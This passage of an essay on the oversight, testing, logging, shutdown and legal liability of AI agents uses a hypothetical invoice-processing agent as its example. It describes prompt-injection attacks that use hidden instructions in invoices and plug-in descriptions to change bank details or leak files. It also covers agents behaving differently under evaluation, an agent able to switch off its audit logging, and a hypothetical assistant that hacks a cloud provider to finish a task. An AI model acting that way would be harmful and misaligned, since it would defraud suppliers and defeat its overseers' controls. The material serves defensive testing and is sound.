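Htin argues in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s online Digest that laws requiring human oversight demand a person's presence without making sure that the person can do the job. When something goes wrong, the person becomes a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system. Htin's example is the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. Htin sees the driver's distraction as a result of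 having to watch a machine that nearly always works.

Htin would therefore treat a deployer as negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work around human limits, especially for high-risk uses. The design should include deliberate friction, such as making a judge write down their reasoning before seeing a computer's risk score. The system should show when it is unsure. Staff should also practise responding to its failures, since most training covers only how to use it when it works.

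The opposing worry is that nobody could meet such a standard. Even the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study let through nearly a quarter of unsafe requests, so a duty to provide oversight that works might put every deployer in breach. After a theft, the approval that let it through will always look careless. Htin warns that a rule requiring what people can't reliably do amounts to "mandating a breach of duty". If a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, a doctor can't verify its findings by eye, however hard they try.

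Htin proposes judging the company on steps it can document in advance, such as answering the 36 questions in a published framework on how people and AI systems collaborate. This is workable, but a company could answer all 36 and still have a manager who approves requests without reviewing them. Htin also claims that if a deployer skips the design steps to save money and harm follows, the breach will be "mathematically evident". That goes too far, because a court would still have to ask whether the missing step would likely have prevented the harm.

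I think Htin is right about presence, and that the worry about unworkable standards is strong when the reviewer has no independent way to check the machine, as in the hospital, but weak when checking is easy. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Yao discusses, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They could have avoided this by looking the cases up, and the court found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers.

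The wholesaler's clerk is in the lawyers' position, since a phone call will settle the question. The company can also add friction at almost no cost by hiding the new account number until the clerk types in the number the supplier read out. The software then compares the two. If the clerk can't open the original email, they have to call the supplier to get a number to type.

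## Testing, logging and stopping an agent

On paper, the rebuilt invoice agent can't change a supplier's bank details, and a clerk has to phone the supplier before changing them. The wholesaler still has to test whether the finished system works that way. The wholesaler also needs records it can use to explain a wrong payment, and a quick way to stop the agent.

### A test plan for the invoice agent

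The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend testing an agent in a sandbox before it does live work. The wholesaler's sandbox would hold a month of real invoices, a copy of the supplier file and a payment system that sends no money. Staff would run five kinds of test there.

1. **Hostile text through every input in the threat model.** Testers hide instructions in invoices, scans, file names and the PDF plug-in's description. They try for each harmful result in turn, such as a changed account or a leaked supplier file.
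2. **Forbidden actions without the model.** Using the agent's own login, a tester asks the database to change an account number and the payment system to pay an unlisted one. Both should refuse. A few runs per rule are enough, because ordinary code normally gives the same answer each time, but they should include odd values such as a negative amount.
3. **Broken approvals.** Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, a framework for evaluating companies' agents, includes missing approvals, stale data and conflicting policies among its test scenarios. At the wholesaler, a tester could alter an amount after the manager has approved it.
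4. **Honest but awkward documents.** Part deliveries and mistyped order numbers show how much legitimate work the controls hold up.
5. **A practice shutdown.** Someone orders a halt, and a colleague times how long it takes for every system to refuse the agent's logins.

Testers should write attacks for the agent they are testing and repeat them. When NIST and British government testers wrote new attacks for a 2024 model, the attacks' success rate rose from 11 per cent to 81 per cent. NIST also recommends reporting each harmful result separately, because an average gives a harmless email the same weight as a stolen set of files.

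The planted invoices should look real, because the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. It is safer to alter genuine invoices and mix them with unaltered ones than to invent a supplier with a name like "Test Supplier Ltd".

Some settings need tuning, such as how unusual an amount must be before the system holds a payment. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recommend choosing the rule for human review on one set of cases, freezing it, and checking it on a separate set. In their tests of agents that audit medical records, two models were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8 and 72.5 per cent). But to qualify at a target of 76 per cent, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of cases and the other 29.6 per cent. A company that compared only the models' accuracy would have missed that difference in staff time.

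### How many trials are enough

If testers try 300 hostile invoices and none succeeds, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate for such attacks is no higher than about 1 per cent. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. Statisticians estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials, a shortcut they call the rule of three. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives the exact formula for n trials as 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

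| Trials without a failure of the defences | Highest failure rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 598 | 0.5% |

The first row comes from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), in which Taneja and Weber use it to criticise trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Both work for a company that makes software for controlling agents, but the arithmetic is standard.

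The result covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried. It also assumes that the trials are independent, but 300 copies of one hidden sentence are closer to a single trial. Spreading 300 trials evenly over six inputs gives each input 50, so the failure rate for each could still be as high as 5.8 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent for every input would take 1,800 trials, which software could probably run overnight.

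*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, also recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. Testers who check only where the money went will count a trial as clean even if the agent copied a false instruction into a field that a clerk will read. If one attack in 300 succeeds, the upper limit on the attack success rate rises to about 1.6 per cent. The testers can't fix that one case, rerun it and report 300 clean results, because the fix changes the system and they have to start the count again.

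Small failure rates add up over many actions, as they do over repeated attacks. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 0.5 per cent failure rate has a 99.3 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unattended actions, about a working week for the wholesaler's agent. If a mistake would be unacceptable even once, the company needs a control that blocks the action.

### Widening the limits in stages

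A staged release tests the agent on real work while its mistakes are still cheap. The wholesaler could use three stages.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What has to happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, one month | Fill in forms that no system acts on, while staff process the invoices as before | Someone explains every difference between the agent's forms and the staff's |
| Limited, two months | Prepare payments of up to $500 to 50 long-standing suppliers | No payment goes to the wrong supplier, and staff can keep up with the held invoices |
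| Full | Prepare payments to all suppliers, within the value of each order | Not applicable, but the wholesaler reviews the limits every quarter |

The phone calls and the manager's daily approval continue at every stage. The ban on editing bank details also remains, because months of processing legitimate invoices provide almost no evidence of how the agent would handle a malicious one.

Taneja and Weber point out that when a person reviews each action, a clean record may show only that the reviewer caught the mistakes. The month-long shadow stage avoids this problem because staff fill in their own forms before seeing the agent's, so the comparison measures the agent alone.

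The wholesaler should also decide in advance how many cases it will count. Under Taneja and Weber's rule, 59 approvals in a row qualify an agent for tasks where the company tolerates a 5 per cent failure rate, and one rejection resets the count to zero. They calculate that an agent whose true failure rate is 5 per cent would need 392 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row. They present this as the burden of the rule, but it is also a weakness, because an agent with a much higher failure rate will eventually pass by luck if the company keeps restarting the count, and the wholesaler gets through 392 approvals in only two days.

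### What the log has to contain

*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) lists the minimum evidence a company should keep for each action that changes something, using a purchasing agent as its example. A log adapted from that list for one of the wholesaler's payments would contain the following.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who set the task, and under what authority | The overnight invoice job, its login and the employee responsible for it |
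| What the agent read | The email and invoice, and the exact text that the software sent to the model |
| What the rules permitted | The version of the payment rules, and the order and supplier record as they stood at that moment |
| What the agent did | The completed form and the payment request, with the amount and account number |
| Who approved it | The manager's login, the time and the list on the screen |
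| What happened outside | The bank's transaction number |
| Which versions ran | The model, its instructions and the PDF plug-in |

The last row adds to Koch and Wellbrock's list. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, points out that model updates can make it harder to identify which system caused an injury. The log also has to include the model's output, because processing the same invoice again may produce a different form.

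Koch and Wellbrock describe a purchasing agent that pauses for approval but stores only an approval code, with no link to the person who approved the purchase or the information they saw. Even if the purchase was proper, nobody can show that afterwards.

The log should also include refusals. Sure argues that a record of what happened doesn't by itself prove that a control worked, and calls for evidence of which condition failed and what the system stopped. If the payment system refuses a payment to an unlisted account, the log entry is evidence that the rule works and may be the first sign of an attack.

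### Where to keep the log, and for how long

An attacker who controls the agent would want to erase the evidence, and an overeager agent might delete logs to free up disk space. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore say that agents should have no write access to logs. At the wholesaler, the mailbox, database and payment system would each send log entries to separate storage, using a login the agent doesn't have.

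Taneja and Weber's software also reveals changes to old log entries. Each entry contains a hash of its own contents, the hash of the previous entry and a signature made with a key that the operator holds. If someone edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. However, Taneja and Weber concede that an agent with enough access to the machine could switch off the software, so that its later actions leave no entry. Comparing the log with the bank statement each day would reveal any missing payments. If the bank made 200 payments and the log contains 198, someone has to trace the two that weren't logged.

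If an invoice agent's full record of each invoice takes two megabytes, the year's 48,000 records take up about 96 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month to store. Agents that work through long tasks produce far more data, much of it repetitive, and the time it takes to find anything is usually a bigger problem than the storage bill.

Privacy law limits what the wholesaler can keep. Invoices contain names and sole traders' bank details, and the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. A complete log also gives thieves a second copy of the supplier file to steal. The wholesaler should leave out passwords and access tokens, restrict who can read the rest, and delete the full text sooner than the short record of each action. It might keep full text for a year and short records for six years, the usual time limit for contract and negligence claims in England.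 After the full text is deleted, a hash of an invoice would be of little use unless the supplier still had the original.

### Stopping the agent

Because the agent works overnight, some events have to stop it automatically:

- The agent's login tries to edit the supplier file, which it never has an honest reason to do.
- The bank reports a payment that the log doesn't contain.
- More than ten proposed changes of bank details arrive in one day.

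Other signs, such as a supplier asking why it hasn't been paid, need a person's judgement. The company can respond at first by stopping only part of the agent's work. For example, the agent could keep reading invoices while the payment system holds every payment.

Anyone in the accounts team should be able to order a halt, but only the finance director, who accepted the remaining risk, should be able to restart the agent. A mistaken halt delays about 200 invoices a day, which usually costs much less than a day of payments to a thief.

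IMDA's framework recommends a way to take malfunctioning agents offline, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*. The wholesaler's full shutdown has five steps.

1. Hold payments in the payment system, because those already scheduled will go out even if the agent is off.
2. Cancel the agent's logins in every system that accepts them, including active sessions and tokens, and then try one to confirm that it fails. Closing the program is not enough if a thief has copied a token.
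3. Copy the logs, the queue and the agent's files before anyone reinstalls the software.
4. Sort out unfinished work. Staff cancel unsent payments, ask the bank to recall sent ones, and reverse changed records one at a time, using the log. Restoring last night's supplier file would also erase the changes that clerks properly made today.
5. Tell the outsiders who need to know.

The Five Eyes agencies also recommend being able to roll an agent back to an earlier version that behaved well. A rollback does not recover lost money, and the earlier version may have the same flaw.

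The company should call its bank first, because the chance of recovering a payment falls by the hour. Soon afterward, it should notify any suppliers whose details may have leaked and its insurer, since many policies require prompt notice. If personal data has leaked, the GDPR has generally given a company 72 hours from discovery to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only for high-risk breaches. American deadlines vary by state. A lawyer should list the deadlines before the agent is launched, because the staff handling a theft won't have time to look them up.

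### What should trigger a new review

The threat model already has a list of changes that make it out of date. Each one also undermines some of the tests.

- **A new tool or login:** repeat the forbidden-action tests on all the tools together, since an agent may use one to get around the limits on another.
- **A new source of text:** send hostile content through it, with enough trials to support a conclusion about that source alone.
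- **A model update:** repeat all the hostile-text tests. Three hundred clean trials on the old model don't show how the new one will behave. Where the vendor allows it, the wholesaler should stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next.
- **A published vulnerability:** try the attack on the company's own agent, and restrict the affected tool until somebody has.

A company using a less robust model should also treat news of a successful attack on another company's more robust model as a warning. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI, reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold.

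Companies should also review accidents and near misses. If a clerk catches a false change to bank details, the wholesaler should add the email that prompted it to its tests and run that test after every update.

### How the records help or hurt in court

Och, a litigator, expects audit trails, version histories and records of human review to affect whether a court resolves causation arguments early or lets them continue into costly document disclosure. A log showing that the vendor had changed the model the night before a wrong payment would also help the wholesaler claim against the vendor. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy advises companies to document their risk controls because jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards.

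The same records can help a claimant. Och warns that lawyers may present a company's AI policy as a duty the company set itself and then failed to meet. The wholesaler can keep a promise to test the listed inputs before launch and after each update, but it will certainly break a promise to "test every agent against all known attacks." Och cites no decided cases, but the advice is sensible however courts rule.

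The most damaging record is probably one of a known risk that nobody addressed. Suppose a tester reports in March that the agent's login can still edit suppliers' phone numbers, and that an administrator could remove the permission in an hour. Nobody removes it. In June, a hostile invoice makes the agent replace a supplier's number, and the clerk's next confirmation call goes to a thief. The March report shows that the company knew of the danger and had an easy way to remove it.

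The wholesaler can avoid this by giving every finding an owner, a deadline and a temporary measure, such as suspending the login until the administrator has changed it. If the company decides to accept a risk, it should record its reasons and the cost of the alternative in the entry. A court could then assess that decision instead of seeing only an oversight, as it would from the March report.

In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a claimant from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, which may reassure companies that worry a fix will look like an admission. Many courts don't extend that protection to the company's investigation report, so the report should include only what the investigators have established. The wholesaler also has to suspend routine deletion once it expects a claim, because courts can penalise a company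 that fails to keep relevant records.

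## How a court would decide whether missing controls were negligent

Suppose the wholesaler had kept its original agent and never introduced the confirmation calls. A hidden line in an invoice changes a supplier's account number, and $250,000 goes to a thief before anyone notices. Judging by past cases about emptied bank accounts, stolen employee records and a chatbot's false promise, a court would probably find the wholesaler careless for skipping the calls, but not for letting payments through without a person approving each one. A claim for damages is less certain to succeed, because the harm is purely financial and much of it falls on the wholesaler itself.

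### To whom the wholesaler owes care

Companies in the United States owe reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. Their duties for other kinds of harm are more limited, according to an article in the legal publication Lawfare. An invoice agent is unlikely to injure anyone, so most claims against the wholesaler would fall under the economic loss rule, which often bars negligence claims for purely financial losses, though states apply it very differently.

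The most helpful precedent for a claimant is the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Dittman v. UPMC*. Employees of UPMC, a hospital group, alleged that hackers had stolen the tax forms, social security numbers and bank details of all 62,000 current and former staff and used them to file false tax returns. Two lower courts dismissed the negligence claim. The trial judge feared hundreds of thousands of lawsuits and saw no accepted standard of care for protecting data. The state's highest court reversed them, holding that an employer must use reasonable care when it stores employees' sensitive data on a system connected to the internet, and that employees can recover purely financial losses if the duty exists independently of a contract. Ropes & Gray (2019) described this as the first state supreme court decision to recognise such a duty. The law firm Duane Morris points out that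 the court relied on UPMC's own conduct in creating the risk by collecting and storing the data.

Other courts have refused to allow such negligence claims. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets, Inc* (2018), hackers had breached a grocery chain's payment systems, and banks that had issued the stolen cards sued the grocer for their costs. The banks had no direct contract with the grocer, but both sides belonged to a card network whose contracts allocated such losses. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to add a negligence claim to those contractual remedies. CU Times (2018) quotes its reasoning that "what matters is not the details of the remedies but their existence." According to WBK's *7th Circuit*, a law firm's note, the First and Third Circuits have also barred similar claims, while the Fifth Circuit allowed one.

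Illinois law is particularly unhelpful to claimants. In 2010, a state appeals court found no duty to protect personal information after a mailing disclosed the details of more than 1,700 former school employees. Fenwick's *Eighth Circuit Finds No Duty for Retailers to Safeguard Personal Data* describes a later federal decision that dismissed a shopper's claim because Illinois does not require retailers to protect customers from hackers unless the retailer and customer have a "special relationship".

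If the wholesaler's agent leaks the supplier file, a sole trader in Pennsylvania could argue that the case resembles *Dittman*, because the wholesaler demanded bank details and chose how to store them. The wholesaler would reply that a supplier is not an employee and that the two already have a contract. In Illinois, the same claim would probably fail before the court examined the agent's permissions.

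English courts also rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's interests. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court struck out a customer's negligence claim after hackers attacked a retailer, partly because data protection law already covered the subject. In the EU, data protection law can be more useful to an individual than negligence. In a 2023 case about Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was appropriate. A sole trader whose details leaked would therefore not need to show which control was missing.

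### The Hand formula

The best-known American test for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge in New York Harbor. In 1944, a tug's crew had been moving mooring lines when the barge broke loose, drifted into a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting harm (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L. Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

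The barge's owner in that case was trying to recover its own loss from others, and the court made it bear part of that loss because it had been careless. The wholesaler would be in the same position if it sued a software vendor over the stolen $250,000. The vendor would argue that a sensible company would have phoned the supplier, and the court would weigh the calls as it would if an outsider were suing the wholesaler.

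Precautions seldom remove a risk entirely, so it is more useful to compare a precaution's cost with the expected loss it prevents. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a false change of bank details costs $250,000, the expected loss is 0.10 × $250,000 = $25,000 a year. Phone calls that prevent 90 per cent of it would save $22,500 and leave an expected loss of $2,500. The table uses the staff costs estimated earlier and treats each kind of approval as an addition to the calls.

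| Precaution | Cost a year | Expected loss prevented | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call for every change of bank details | $7,200 | $22,500 | Yes |
| One daily approval of the payment list | $3,600 | At most $2,500 | Only if it also prevents at least $1,100 of other losses |
| Separate approval of every payment | $144,000 | At most $2,500 | No |

Daily approval is a closer call than it seemed when staff time was the only consideration. Catching false bank details does not fully justify its cost, so it must also prevent other losses, such as payments to the wrong supplier. A 1.1 per cent yearly chance of preventing a $100,000 mistake would cover the difference. Approving every payment separately is clearly not justified, because with the same probabilities, the possible theft would have to reach $14.4 million before the extra $144,000 was worth spending.

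### How far the figures can move

The calls remain worthwhile as long as the yearly chance of the theft is above $7,200 ÷ (0.90 × $250,000), or 3.2 per cent, which is about one theft every 31 years. The wholesaler's lawyer could also dispute the other figures, and each change would raise the break-even chance.

| Assumption | Yearly chance at which the calls pay for themselves |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 3.2% |
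| Calls prevent only half the expected loss | 5.8% |
| Each call takes 30 minutes instead of 15 | 6.4% |
| The likely loss is $80,000 | 10% |
| All three changes | 36% |

Nobody has good data on how often thieves send hostile invoices to mid-sized wholesalers, so both sides would hire experts to estimate the probability. The claimant's expert would know that a theft had occurred, which makes any earlier estimate of 1 per cent look foolish even if it was sensible at the time. The size of the loss is easier to estimate, because the wholesaler knows how much it pays each supplier and how long each usually waits before complaining about a missed payment.

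A defendant can also propose a cheaper precaution. If the 120 changes a year that involve the largest suppliers account for most of the money at risk, calling only those suppliers would cost $1,800 a year. The claimant would then have to show that calling the other suppliers would prevent enough smaller thefts to justify the remaining $5,400.

Few trials involve calculations this simple. American jurors normally decide whether a defendant was careless, and judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonable person would have done, without giving them a formula. A jury would still hear that nobody made the phone call, which would have cost $15 for a clerk to make.

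### When a whole trade lags behind

The wholesaler might argue that other companies also let agents change bank details without a call. Custom is evidence of reasonable care, but Hand ruled in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that it is not conclusive. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed the forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand still held the owners of the two tugs responsible, because a radio was cheap and reliable, and wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

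In 2025, fewer than half of the organisations in SailPoint's survey had policies to secure their AI agents. The survey would only weakly support a wholesaler without controls, especially as phoning a supplier requires no new technology. Common practice is a better defence for a company that didn't adopt an expensive or unproven measure, such as rebuilding its whole payment system around a design like CaMeL.

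In many states, breaking a safety statute can count as negligence in itself, but only if lawmakers meant the statute to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm. The AI statutes described earlier would rarely help someone who lost money because an invoice agent was redirected. Official guidance is likely to matter more, and two cases about online banking show how judges use it.

### Patco v. People's United Bank

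The First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012) concerned a small building contractor in Maine. Over seven days in May 2009, thieves who had an employee's password and answers to security questions tried to move $588,851 out of Patco's account. Ocean Bank blocked or recovered part of the money, leaving a loss of about $345,000.

The bank had bought a system that scored each transaction for risk. Patco's normal payments scored between 10 and 214, but the first theft scored 790. The thieves used an unfamiliar computer and sent large sums to people Patco had never paid. Nobody at the bank looked at the scores or phoned Patco. The thefts stopped only after one of Patco's owners received a notice by post about failed transfers.

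Ocean Bank had also weakened its own system. It originally asked security questions for transactions above $100,000 or with a high risk score. In 2008 it lowered the threshold to $1, so customers had to answer the questions for every payment, and malicious software had many more chances to record the answers. After the change, a suspicious payment triggered only the same questions as an ordinary one.

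The case arose under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which states have adopted to govern electronic payments between businesses and banks. The bank normally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment. It can shift the loss to the customer if the two agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The First Circuit decided that Ocean Bank's procedure was not commercially reasonable, stressing the bank's "collective failures", not any single one. Other banks used password-generating devices or checked suspicious payments by hand, and Ocean Bank knew that this kind of fraud was increasing.

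Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012) emphasises that the bank lost on this point even though its technology fully complied with federal guidance. A wholesaler would have a similar problem if it bought a well-reviewed agent, switched off its warnings or left them unread, and then relied on the vendor's compliance certificate in its defence.

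The court also noted that Ocean Bank started reviewing suspicious payments soon after the theft, and treated this as a sign that doing so earlier would not have been hard. If a defendant disputes that a precaution was feasible, the federal rule on later repairs doesn't stop a claimant from using those repairs to show that it was.

### Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth

The Eighth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014). Choice, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers, lost $440,000 when a thief used an employee's stolen login to wire the money to Cyprus. BancorpSouth had offered "dual control", which requires a second employee to approve each payment, but Choice declined it and signed a waiver. Four months before the theft, Choice forwarded a warning about this type of fraud to the bank, which recommended dual control again.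 Choice replied that one employee was often alone in the office.

The court put the whole loss on Choice. It observed that one employee could prepare a payment in the morning and another could approve it in the afternoon, so a small staff was not much of an obstacle. A wholesaler that turned off its vendor's approval step because the accounts manager was often out would struggle to defend that decision on similar grounds.

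Choice also argued that a reasonable bank would have a person check every payment for anything odd. The Eighth Circuit rejected this argument. The bank had about 400,000 customers with checking accounts and presented evidence that individual review would be impracticable. The wholesaler could cite this reasoning to defend its decision not to approve each of 48,000 payments separately.

Both sides accepted federal guidance from 2005 as the standard, but the court recognised that guidance on computer crime can go out of date. By 2010, thieves could imitate a customer's computer as well as steal a password, so the 2005 measures might no longer have been enough. BancorpSouth won partly because it had added dual control since 2005. A company that suffers a theft in 2028 may likewise find that following the Five Eyes agencies' 2026 advice is no longer enough.

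### What the banking cases can and cannot settle

Neither decision is a negligence precedent. Under Article 4A, the judge decides whether security was commercially reasonable, and the First Circuit dismissed Patco's separate negligence claim because the statute already set the standard of care. Security also has to be reasonable only for the particular bank and customer, not the best available. Still, Pierce Atwood argued in *Bank's Security Measures Held "Commercially 'Un'reasonable"* that the reasoning in *Patco* has implications for any business that holds customer data or operates online. That seems right as a prediction of how lawyers will use the case, since both courts considered what the bank knew, what others did and how hard the missing step would have been.

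Article 4A would apply directly if the wholesaler tried to recover the stolen $250,000 from its bank, and the wholesaler would probably lose. The payment came from the wholesaler's system with a valid login, so the bank would argue that its customer had authorised it. Even if the payment was unauthorised, the wholesaler would bear the loss if the bank had properly followed a commercially reasonable security procedure. The wholesaler could avoid the loss only by proving that the thief did none of three things: work through someone it trusted with payments, gain access to its payment system, or obtain the necessary information from a source it controlled. A thief who hijacked the wholesaler's agent has probably done at least one of these.

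An English wholesaler would also find it hard to blame its bank. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank generally must carry out a payment its customer has clearly authorised, even if a fraudster tricked the customer into it.

### Blaming the chatbot, or the lack of rules

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a remarkable submission. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

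The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss in negligence because the airline was advising its own customer. The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website. A supplier who relied on a false payment promise from the wholesaler's agent could make a similar claim.

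Companies have also argued that they can't be at fault when nobody has written down what security they need. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Federal Trade Commission accused a hotel group of poor security after three hacks exposed more than 619,000 payment card accounts. Wyndham said it had no fair notice of what the law required. The Third Circuit disagreed because the statute required comparing the probable harm to consumers with the cost of stronger security, so a company could work out that very weak protection might be unlawful. That comparison closely resembles the Hand formula.

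Three years later, in *LabMD v. FTC*, the Eleventh Circuit overturned an order requiring a medical laboratory to introduce a "reasonably designed" security programme. An employee had exposed the details of about 9,300 patients through file-sharing software. The court assumed that careless security could be unlawful, but held that the order was too vague to enforce because it didn't say what the company had to do. A damages claim concerns a particular past loss, so it doesn't face quite the same problem. Even so, a lawyer suing the wholesaler would do better to allege that nobody phoned the supplier than that its AI governance was inadequate.

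### Whether the control would have stopped the loss

A claimant ordinarily has to show that the loss would more likely than not have been avoided if the defendant had taken care. If the phone calls stop nine thefts in ten, the claimant easily meets this test. To argue otherwise, the wholesaler would have to point to something unusual about the case, such as the thief having also taken over the supplier's phone line.

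A claimant would find it much harder to rely on the lack of an ordinary approval prompt. A deployer with no prompt could cite the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which people using a conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests, and argue that a person would probably have approved the theft anyway. The claimant would answer that a careful company would have used one of the better screens from the same experiment. The claimant therefore has to describe the missing control precisely, because proving that the deployer lacked the weakest version may not be enough to win.

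It can also be hard to prove what the agent did. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, some of whom thought it could be nearly impossible for a claimant to find out what went wrong inside a model. They also warned that an agent's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted. Yao proposes letting courts draw conclusions against a company that controlled the logging if the records are missing or selective. Many claims about an invoice agent would not require proof of what happened inside the model. If the payment log proves that the database accepted the new account number without a clerk's login, the supplier doesn't have to explain why the model obeyed a hidden instruction.

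### Crimes and surprises

A defendant may accept all this but argue that the thief caused the loss. American courts usually reject that defence if the crime was the kind the precaution was meant to prevent. A lower court in *Dittman* treated the hackers' crime as a reason to find no duty, but according to Duane Morris, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court made clear that criminal acts by third parties do not remove a company's duty to protect the data. The wholesaler would also struggle to argue that a hostile invoice was unforeseeable, given the public warnings. Whittaker's summary suggests that English law protects defendants more, unless the danger was obvious.

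If no attacker was involved, the company would argue that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour. The working group convened by IMDA separates three things a company might foresee: that harm could happen, what type of harm it would be, and exactly how it would happen. The law generally does not require a company to have been able to foresee exactly how the harm would happen. If a trading agent causes losses by stealing from other users' accounts, its deployer may not have expected theft, but it should have expected that a trading agent could cause financial loss. By the same reasoning, a payment to the wrong supplier is a foreseeable type of harm even if nobody had imagined how the agent would come to make it.

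In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) makes a similar argument about personal injuries caused by agents. If a novel or obscure chain of events were a complete defence, developers could escape responsibility because their systems were hard to understand. Abungu would have judges recognise a duty of care for broad categories of case and consider the detailed facts when deciding breach and causation. That would allow more injured people to establish a duty without making developers liable for every injury.

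Some outcomes may still be too remote. IMDA's group discussed a hypothetical AI personal assistant that is told to book a class. When it can't open a file it needs, it hacks the cloud provider hosting the file and leaks other people's data. The group thought this was arguably an abnormal escalation from an everyday task. Others replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so the risk was foreseeable. That argument is too broad, because it would make any harm foreseeable. A court would probably want evidence that agents had done something similar before, and such evidence is becoming easier to find.

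### Dividing the loss

Several parties are often partly to blame. Suppose a carelessly written PDF plug-in helps an attacker steal the supplier file, and a fraudster uses the file to trick a supplier out of $100,000. A jury might assign 60 per cent of the fault to the wholesaler for giving the agent too much access, 30 per cent to the plug-in's maker, and 10 per cent to the supplier for ignoring an obvious warning. The supplier would recover $90,000. In some states the wholesaler would pay only its $60,000 share. In others the supplier could collect the full $90,000 from the wholesaler, which would then have to seek $30,000 from the plug-in's maker.

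A victim's own carelessness can reduce or eliminate the award. Most American states reduce it in proportion to the victim's share of the fault, but many of them award nothing to a victim who was mostly to blame. A few, including Maryland and Virginia, traditionally award nothing to a victim who was careless at all. English courts reduce the award by whatever share they consider fair.

Courts have already decided who bears losses from false bank details sent by email. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), a federal court in Florida put the loss on a buyer that had received conflicting payment instructions and had not phoned the seller to check. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker used a car dealer's email account to send false instructions to another dealer, which paid the hacker more than $700,000. The Sixth Circuit ordered further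 proceedings on whether each dealer had taken ordinary care and how to divide the loss. These cases qualify the general rule that an unpaid supplier can claim its price. If the thief wrote from the supplier's mailbox, the wholesaler may be able to pass part of the loss to the supplier, but its position will be much better if someone phoned the supplier to check the bank details.

IMDA's group used what each party could control as the starting point for dividing responsibility between developers and deployers. A model developer can disclose the model's weaknesses and train it to follow instructions. The company that builds the agent can test it and provide approval features, and the deployer can decide what to use it for. On that view, the vendor should bear a large share of the responsibility if its product ignored an approval setting, and so should the wholesaler if it never switched the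 setting on.

Contracts often change this division. If the wholesaler pays $1,000 a month for its agent and the vendor limits its liability to a year's fees, the wholesaler can recover at most $12,000 of a $250,000 loss from the vendor. American courts usually enforce such limits between businesses, although many make exceptions for fraud or gross negligence. In England, a limit in a vendor's standard terms generally has to be reasonable.

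Article 4A is unusual because companies generally can't contract out of its rules on who bears a loss. Ocean Bank's agreement limited its liability to gross negligence and six months of fees, but Patco still won its appeal. A contract can still add to a customer's costs, however. In *Choice Escrow*, the customer bore the $440,000 loss, and the Eighth Circuit allowed the bank to pursue the customer for legal fees as well under an indemnity clause.

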